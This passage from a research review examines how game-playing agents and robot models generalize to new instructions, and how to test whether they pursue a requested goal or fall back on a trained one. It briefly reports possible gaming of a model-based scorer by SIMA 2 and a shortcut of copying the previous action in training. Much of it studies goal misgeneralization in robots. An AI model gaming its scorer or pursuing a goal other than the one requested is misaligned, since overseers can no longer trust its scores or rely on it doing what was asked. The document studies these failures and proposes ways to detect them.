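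This figure counts task types, each of which had 15 starting configurations. If one success in 15 were enough for a type to count, an agent that succeeded only 5% of the time on every type would be expected to complete about 27 of the 50. The count therefore shows that SIMA 2 could do many more kinds of task than SIMA 1, but it doesn't measure how reliably SIMA 2 did them.

In ASKA, a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village, SIMA 1 could generally do only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus by reading the button labels. Its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game.

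The researchers also recruited people who played video games but had never tried these two. On their first attempts, these players succeeded on roughly 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. Bolton and colleagues suggest that SIMA 2's first performance in a new game is approaching a human newcomer's, but caution against reading too much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly. People also learned quickly and no longer counted as newcomers after two or three tasks.

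The comparison is particularly uneven in Minecraft. The people received only written instructions on the controls and basic rules, whereas Gemini had learned a good deal about the game in pretraining. ASKA only became available in June 2024, so Gemini had probably learned less about it.

In a third unfamiliar game, The Gunk, a person guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a series of instructions. The player has to clear away black and red sludge with a suction device, which no training game had included. SIMA 2 worked out how to use it from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen, so being able to read helped it find out how to reach the goal as well as understand what the goal was.

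### Practising tasks that another model sets

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggests a task that looks achievable from the current situation, and SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts and repeats the process. Unlike XLand, which could score only goals written as formulas, this method accepts any sentence as a goal, but it relies on a model's judgement of whether the agent succeeded.

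Bolton and colleagues first tested the training method on a fixed list of ASKA tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on less than a quarter of them, but after several rounds it scored above 50 on every task. Its average score eventually exceeded that of people with at least several hours of experience in the game. However, the same Gemini-based scorer produced both the training scores and the final ones, so some of the improvement could reflect SIMA 2 learning what earns high scores from that scorer.

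A second experiment provides better evidence that SIMA 2 gained useful skills. Gemini chose the practice tasks and focused on skills the agent lacked, such as using ASKA's crafting menu. People then gave the agent step-by-step instructions for the early game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The agent had practised in ASKA before both results, so neither is zero-shot. To test transfer, the researchers used Genie 3, a model that generates realistic scenes for an agent to move through. After practising in city scenes, SIMA 2 scored higher on most test tasks in natural scenes, such as finding a red mushroom. These tasks mainly required finding and approaching things, so they tested transfer to new objects and places more than to new kinds of goal.

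### Where the breadth comes from

SIMA 2's breadth could come from Gemini's pretraining, the gameplay data or both. Bolton and colleagues tested Gemini models without the gameplay training on automatically scored tasks from the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and Pro 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Pretraining on language and images therefore did not teach the models to play with a keyboard and mouse.

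SIMA 1, by contrast, had learned to control several games, and its training overlapped heavily with SIMA 2's. But it had no language pretraining and could do very little in new games. Together, these results suggest that SIMA 2 learned control from gameplay and got much of its understanding of goals from pretraining.

The most direct support for this comes from new ways of describing a goal. When a user asked SIMA 2 to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. The instructions in its gameplay data were all in English, but it could also follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin. Given pictures of an axe and a tree, it chopped down a tree. Gemini acts as the goal encoder from the corridor example, and it can handle many descriptions that never appeared in the gameplay data.

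These are selected demonstrations without success rates, and most end in familiar behaviour. SIMA 2 had moved towards objects thousands of times, so it only had to work out which object the user meant.

Comparing the two versions of SIMA can't isolate the effect of language pretraining because several other things changed. SIMA 2 also had a different image processor, bridge data, reinforcement learning, three new training games and the ability to reason in words. Better vision alone could explain some of its success. For instance, SIMA 1 had already learned the word "campfire" but had difficulty recognizing a campfire in ASKA's graphics.

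Knowledge of the game is another possible explanation. An agent may understand "craft a pickaxe" but not know which materials to use. Bolton and colleagues suspect that SIMA 1 did badly in Minecraft partly because it lacked such knowledge and partly because the game looks unusually abstract. SIMA 2's improvement in ASKA is harder to attribute to memorized facts, although general knowledge about survival games would have helped.

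To separate these factors, one could train two agents on the same gameplay, with the same image processor, and give only one a pretrained language component. A second experiment could keep the Gemini core and vary the number of training games. The SIMA 2 study includes neither experiment, so it doesn't show how many games are enough once an agent understands language.

The gameplay training also weakened some of Gemini's original abilities. After reinforcement learning, SIMA 2's scores were 8% lower than the original model's on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and almost 20% lower on a science test. Bolton and colleagues regard these losses as modest. They don't report whether the agent became worse at interpreting unusual instructions.

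### Training on many games or on one

Two ByteDance agents released in late 2025 used the same screen, keyboard and mouse interface but differed greatly in how varied their training was. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a model trained on over 500 billion tokens (small units of data), including more than 20,000 hours of game recordings and data from ordinary computer use. The model did nearly as well as first-time human players in 3D web games it hadn't seen before, and its success rate on Minecraft tasks was about twice that of the previous best model.

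The general interface became an advantage only with enough data. Agents trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens did no better in Minecraft with it than with an interface that had higher-level commands for the items on the screen. But because every game used the same controls, the researchers could keep adding recordings from new games in the same format.

A network trained on recordings of play could also do well in training by ignoring the goal and copying its last action. In the Game-TARS data, over 90% of actions repeated the previous one, for example because the player was holding down a key to walk. To prevent this shortcut, the researchers halved the weight of each successive repeat. In a run of ten identical actions, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, adding up to just under 2. The first action, where the player changed what they were doing, therefore counts for about half the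 total instead of a tenth.

*Lumine* (2025) describes an agent of the same name trained on a single game, the open-world adventure Genshin Impact. The agent started from a pretrained vision and language model with seven billion parameters and learned from 1,731 hours of ordinary play, 200 hours of instruction data and 15 hours of reasoning data. It succeeded on over 80% of short instructed tasks in Genshin Impact. Without further training, it completed 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail.

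An agent therefore does not always need training on many games to play a new one. However, all three are role-playing games with a similar style, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from the developer of Genshin Impact. Story missions also differ from SIMA's tasks. In a story mission, the game shows the player one objective after another, so an agent can get a long way by following them. An agent following a user's instructions sometimes has to ignore the objective on the screen.

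### Beating Minecraft by writing code

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that agents completed a much longer task through a different interface. The researchers put four agents, each running Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, into a randomly generated Minecraft world with the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The researchers added no training, strategy or tools specific to the game, apart from a standard software library for controlling a character.

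The agents played by writing short programs, without seeing the screen or pressing keys. A program might tell the character to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron within 16 blocks. The library carried out the movements and returned text describing the result, and the agent then wrote its next program. Half the programs ran for more than 33 seconds, whereas SIMA 2 had to control its character's movements directly.

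This interface removes most of the difficulty that made the untuned Gemini models fail in the SIMA 2 tests. The library gives the exact position of every block and creature nearby, even behind solid rock, and an add-on plans routes around obstacles. Players find the portal to the dragon, for example, by throwing an object that flies towards it. One agent recorded the exact flight of two throws from different places and calculated where the lines crossed, which was 43 metres from the portal room. An agent that had only the picture would have had to estimate both directions.

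The two results are compatible because a Gemini model can have the knowledge needed to finish Minecraft and still be unable to play it with a keyboard and mouse. But comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because Gemini 4 Argon is also newer than the models in the SIMA 2 study. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen "remains much harder".

The run does show a team of agents pursuing one goal through many failures. The agents died 605 times, even though the game was set to Easy, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. The dragon killed them 69 times. They fought it for hours while crystals on nearby pillars kept restoring its health. About 21 hours into the run, one agent identified the problem and worked out how to reach the crystals by stacking dirt. By the definitions used here, the agents were pursuing the goal faithfully in the earlier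 attacks but lacked the skill to achieve it.

It was a single run, so it can't show how often such a team would succeed. Two community projects had also reported killing the dragon, one with ready-made high-level tools and the other in a fixed world without hostile monsters. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* compares the method with the one OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used that month to clear a starting area in World of Warcraft, also without screenshots.

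Killing the dragon is also one of the most familiar goals in Minecraft, and Faldor and colleagues note that the model already knew a lot about the game and the software library. A harder test of goal pursuit would give the same team an unusual goal that conflicts with normal play, such as protecting the dragon from other players.

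## Tests that tell pursuit of a new goal from a return to a familiar one

If someone asks the Minecraft agents to protect the dragon and it dies, the agents may have tried to guard it and failed, or they may have attacked it, as players usually do. Both count as failures in a success rate, so we also need to record which goal the agents pursued.

### Two robots with the same success rate

In an invented example, two household robots have learned to fetch a mug and a sponge. Each then gets 100 requests for a stapler and 100 for a roll of tape, neither of which it had to fetch in training. All four objects are on the table every time, in random positions. Both robots bring the right object in 30% of trials. An observer also notes which object each robot was trying to fetch.

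| Robot | Goal given | Stapler | Tape | Mug | Sponge | No identifiable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stapler | 30 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 63 |
| A | Tape | 3 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 63 |
| B | Stapler | 30 | 0 | 66 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Tape | 0 | 30 | 3 | 65 | 2 |

When robot A fails, it usually wanders or freezes, which is a capability failure. Robot B nearly always fetches something, and the wrong objects it fetches are almost all ones it was trained to fetch, so it has returned to familiar goals. The tape is a useful control because robot B wasn't trained to fetch it and nobody asked for it. If robot B grabbed objects at random when asked for the stapler, it would pick the tape as often as the mug, but it never picks the tape.

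The table has to record attempts separately from successes. A robot that always reached for the right object but dropped it 70% of the time would also have a 30% success rate, even though all its trials would be in the correct column.

Robot B's mistakes also depend on the request. It tends to bring the mug instead of the stapler, and the sponge instead of the tape. A robot that made these swaps every time would never bring the right object, but an observer could work out each request from what it brought. The mutual information between request and behaviour would be one bit, the most that two equally common requests allow. A test that measured only whether instructions affect behaviour would give this robot a perfect score.

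In special cases, a success rate can show that the agent returned to a familiar goal, as in the two-object negation test, where the agent scored below chance. Usually, experimenters need another way to work out which goal the agent pursued.

### Removing or replacing the instruction

A simple test is to leave the instruction blank. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with three VLAs that had learned the simulated tasks in LIBERO. They also built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives counterfactual instructions in LIBERO's scenes. Some of its 50 tasks involve objects that were only background in training, some have several steps, and some use objects absent from fine-tuning. The researchers recorded how often each model completed the requested task and how often it completed the task paired with the scene in training.

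| Model | Original tasks, with instruction | Original tasks, blank instruction | New instruction, requested task done | New instruction, original task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

If a model performs worse without an instruction, it is sensitive to the instruction, but it wouldn't necessarily follow a different one. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69% of the original tasks without an instruction, so the scene was usually enough to trigger the trained behaviour. π0 completed only 18.5%, but when it received a new instruction, it completed the original task almost five times as often as the requested one. The blank instruction may have disrupted π0 simply because it was unusual input.

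The last two columns are a small version of the table of goals given and pursued. In at least 26% of π0.5's episodes, the robot completed neither task, so the columns don't show which goal it pursued. Fang and colleagues therefore also counted how often the gripper touched each object. π0.5 touched the requested object in 31% of episodes and the original task's object in 66%. Contact can reveal an attempt that ended in a drop, but a robot may touch both objects or brush against one on its way to the other. On the tasks with background objects, π0's two contact rates add up to 108%, so it touched both objects in at least 8% of episodes.

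To test whether the familiar object was drawing the arm away, the researchers removed it from those scenes and gave the same instructions. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%, and π0.5's success rose from 24% to 54%. The robots therefore already had the skills for many of the requests they had failed. But removing an object also reduces clutter, which may have made the tasks easier. A control that removed an unrelated object would show how much this mattered.

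Replacing an instruction is a valid test only if the model receives the replacement. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes a fault in the released evaluation code for the LIBERO-PRO benchmark. When the benchmark changed a task, the code still gave the model the original instruction but scored the model on the new task. A model that followed its instruction perfectly would have appeared to ignore it, so results from the uncorrected code need checking.

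The researchers corrected the fault for their own tests. They also wrote a program that read the new instruction and used exact object positions to carry it out. On the changed tasks in LIBERO's Object suite, the program succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 11% of its trials. Impossible requests therefore did not cause π0.5's low score.

### Strengthening the instruction at test time

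SIMA's guidance method exaggerated the difference that an instruction made to the scores of possible actions. Fang and colleagues apply the same idea directly to a robot's movements. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, computes one movement using the instruction and another from the images alone:

final movement = movement from images + ω × (movement with instruction − movement from images)

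When ω is 1, the instruction has its ordinary effect. If the model would move the hand 10 cm towards the familiar object given only the images, and 4 cm given the images and the instruction, then setting ω to 3 moves the hand 8 cm in the opposite direction. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more on the images. Larger values made the movements less accurate.

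The movement based on images alone can come from the same model given a blank instruction, or from a separate model trained without instructions. The table shows the results for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF.

| Guidance | Requested task done | Original task done | Original object touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Same model, blank instruction | 16.8% | 43.5% | 59.8% |
| Separate model | 21.7% | 36.2% | 52.2% |

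With the separate model, completions of the original task fell by about 25 percentage points, but completions of the requested task rose by less than 9. Contact with the original object fell by only 13 points, so in some episodes the arm probably still went for that object but didn't finish the original task. The drop in completions of the original task therefore overstates how much the robot's aim improved.

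Another common way to prepare a network for guidance is to blank out the instruction at random during training. When the researchers tried this with π0.5, its success rate on the tasks with background objects fell from 24% to 4%. They suggest that training with blanks made the model depend even less on language.

Guidance also raised average success on a real robot arm by 17 percentage points. One scene used objects that the robot had not handled in fine-tuning. Without guidance, the robot succeeded with a cube in five of ten trials, and in four of the five failures it returned to trained behaviour.

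### Labelling what a failure resembles

Automatic checks for two tasks can miss a robot doing a third. For *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, a human annotator watched videos of 381 episodes in which the experimenters had changed π0.5's instruction or scene. The annotator compared each episode with the original behaviour, the behaviour the change required, and the other training tasks. The table shows five of the changes and the overall totals.

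| Change | Original task | Another training task | Changed requirement | No coherent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New verb | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Several parts of the instruction | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| New destination | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two objects swapped | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Target moved 10 cm | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| All 381 episodes | 200 | 59 | 101 | 16 |

The new destinations are from the Spatial suite. The totals include approximate matches but leave out five episodes in which the robot mixed parts of different tasks. Counting those five, 69% of episodes followed familiar behaviour, 27% followed or nearly followed the changed requirement, and 4% collapsed without any structure. In 90 episodes, familiar behaviour could still have been correct, for example because the target had moved only slightly. Excluding these raises the share of familiar behaviour to 87%.

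These percentages depend on which changes the experimenters chose, so they don't estimate how often a robot would fail in ordinary use. The pattern also holds for GR00T-N1.7, a second model with a different design, which followed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests and the changed requirement in 14%. After remedial training with added scenes, π0.5 met the changed requirement in 48% of tests, though its fine-tuning method had also changed.

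Labels like these require judgement, so a second annotator independently labelled 117 of the episodes. The two agreed on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of cases. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.78, which implies that the annotators would have agreed about 58% of the time by chance. On the seven more detailed labels, they agreed in 74% of cases. The researchers also automatically compared 99 episodes from the Goal suite that the annotator had labelled as familiar with the demonstrations. In 87 of them, the demonstration with the most similar movements belonged to the task the annotator had named.

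The second row of the table shows that a model can be sensitive to an instruction's wording without pursuing the task it describes. Given the new instruction, π0.5 switched to another training task in 21 of 30 episodes and never did the instructed task. The new words affected its choice, since it should usually have stayed with the original task if it had ignored them.

The robot also used its vision. When the experimenters moved an object it had wrongly chosen, the arm followed the object in all nine episodes. An experimenter who tested only whether π0.5 responded to words and images would have found that it responded to both.

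### Partial credit for reaching and grasping

Many robot tests award points for each part of a task, which can hide the difference between trying a new task and repeating an old one. A robot told to iron a shirt may earn points for picking up the iron, even if it picks up the nearest object regardless of the instruction.

This problem complicates the results in Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. They introduced DreamZero, an Nvidia robot model built from a video generator, which predicts both the robot's actions and a video of what will happen. On ten tasks absent from its training, including ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% task progress, compared with 16.3% for pretrained vision-language-action models that had also trained on DreamZero's robot data.

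Ye and colleagues observed that the pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which they say explains the partial progress. They don't report how often this happened, so we can't tell how much of the 16.3% reflects understanding of the requests. Some of DreamZero's score may have come from the same behavior.

A second experiment, with a single-arm robot, reports completed tasks as well. Each model made 40 attempts at tasks involving new verbs.

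| Model | Average progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 33% | 3 of 40 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 31% | 5 of 40 |
| DreamZero | 49% | 9 of 40 |

DreamZero's advantage over π0.5 is larger when measured by completed tasks than by progress. π0.5 made slightly more progress than GR00T N1.6 but completed fewer tasks, although a difference of two attempts could easily be chance.

Scores for partial progress would be more informative with a control. Experimenters could run the same scene with an unrelated instruction, score it as if the robot had received the real one, and subtract that score from the original. The difference would be the progress that depends on the instruction.

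DreamZero's predicted videos offer another way to check which goal it is pursuing. Ye and colleagues found that the robot generally did what its video showed, and that most of its failures came from mistakes in the video. An observer could check whether a faulty video showed a familiar task or a failed attempt at the requested one.

### Reading and replacing internal states

An ordinary VLA has no video to inspect, but its internal representation may contain similar information. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* examined 45 episodes in which a changed instruction had led π0.5 to perform another training task. Keeping the scene fixed, the study gave the network each of the ten training instructions and recorded the representation that its action component reads. It then checked which of these ten representations was closest to the one for the changed instruction.

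In 34 of the 45 cases, the closest one belonged to the task the robot had actually performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified the right task in 22 cases, and guessing would have been right in four or five. The robot's choice was therefore often detectable in the network, and similar wording didn't fully explain the matches.

The experimenters also replaced the representation to test whether it controlled the choice, since the correlation alone couldn't establish that. They put π0.5 in a familiar scene with its original instruction, but at every decision they substituted the representation from another task whose target object was also present. They tested 50 pairs of tasks, four times each.

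| Outcome | Original representation | Replaced representation |
|---|---|---|
| Arm ended nearer the other task's object | 0 of 200 | 109 of 200 |
| Completed the original task | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Completed the other task | Not reported | 0 of 200 |

Replacing the representation redirected the arm in over half of the episodes, and in 121 of 200 with GR00T-N1.7. But the robot never completed the other task. The substituted representation described the other task's opening scene and did not change as the arm moved, so it gave the robot no current information about its progress.

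The substitution included visual information as well as the instruction, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of language. Another test kept the scene fixed and replaced the instruction's representation for a single decision. The planned movement shifted more towards the movement demonstrated for the substituted instruction than towards movements demonstrated for other tasks. This shows that the instruction's representation influences action, but not that a new instruction will produce the right representation.

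Different parts of a network can also suggest different goals. In the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues found that the value network that had guided the agent's training assigned the highest value to reaching the wall at the end of the level. But when they made the wall passable, the agent kept moving right and went through it in all 114 episodes where it got there. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its value network would have expected it to stop at the wall.

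### Scoring behaviour as goal-directed

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test that needs no human labels. It compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. Either the agent was pursuing some goal R, or it was following some rule d for choosing actions without a goal. They call the second kind of policy a device:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) p(d)

The first sum averages the path's probability over the possible goals, and the second averages it over the possible devices. By the formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

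They tried this on a small grid where the goal could be any accessible square. The table gives negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
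| Gets stuck when the starting position changes | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever the goal is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly identifies the third case as a capability failure. But it gives the second and fourth cases the same probability, even though one agent goes to the wrong place and the other pursues the right goal. Low reward doesn't always separate these cases either. A robot that steadily goes for the stapler and then drops it would be goal-directed and earn little reward, so it could meet the formal definition even though its aim is right.

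The same method can estimate which goal the agent pursued, because the probability of a goal R given the path τ is proportional to p(τ | R) p(R). Suppose a mug and a stapler are at opposite ends of a corridor and are equally likely to be the goal. An agent steps towards its goal 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. After five steps towards the mug, the mug is 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely as the stapler to be the goal. If both objects are at the same end, the five steps provide no evidence about which one is the goal. A good test scene therefore puts the requested object and the familiar one in different directions.

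Repeating this calculation for every request would fill in the table of goals given and pursued. The calculation works on a small grid because the experimenters can list every possible goal. Nobody can do that for a household robot, and the calculation might classify an agent pursuing an unlisted goal as a device. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for goals and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

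### What determines the familiar goal an agent falls back on

These tests can show that robot B prefers the mug to the tape, but not why. Brown and Young studied how such preferences form, using maze agents that receive no goal input. The agents trained to reach objects in three colours and four shapes, which makes 12 possible goals. The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal, producing 108 training histories in total.

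They then gave every agent a choice between two objects. The test used 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape, which makes 276 pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Varying the mazes matters because one object can be in the way of another. When Langosco and colleagues offered their agent a yellow gem and a red line, they excluded cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

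The scores that summarize each agent's preferences follow a simple formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, the difference in their scores is 1. If it also chooses B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. An erratic agent, or one that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would not fit such scores. These agents' choices mostly did fit, so a limited number of paired choices can predict which option an agent will choose in other pairs.

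Of the features, a cross shape attracted the agents most and the colour black least. Training on one feature could also change how much an agent valued another.

To explain how earlier goals persist, Brown and Young model each object's score as the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the total reaches a target. Suppose all features are equally salient, their values start at zero, and the target is 4. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black cross.

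| Feature | After the red cross | After the black cross | Trained only on the black cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The black cross starts the second stage with a score of 2 because of its shape. Training only has to add another 2, which it divides between "cross" and "black". Nothing reduces the value of "red", so the red cross ends with a score of 5 and the black cross with 4. The agent would choose the red cross about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the black one.

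The numbers are invented, but the real agents showed the same three effects. Values from the first stage persisted, features shared by both goals became stronger, and the other feature of the second goal gained less value than it would have without the shared feature.

The full model allows for unequal salience and for effects of one feature on another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse. A version that included every stage but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered more than their order.

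The experiments used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one training run for each history, so other agents may favor different features. Experimenters could test how a goal input changes these preferences by giving a goal-conditioned agent the same paired choices with different requests. If its scores are the same for every request, the input has no effect on its choices. If they change but the requested object doesn't score highest, the agent is responding to the request without pursuing it.
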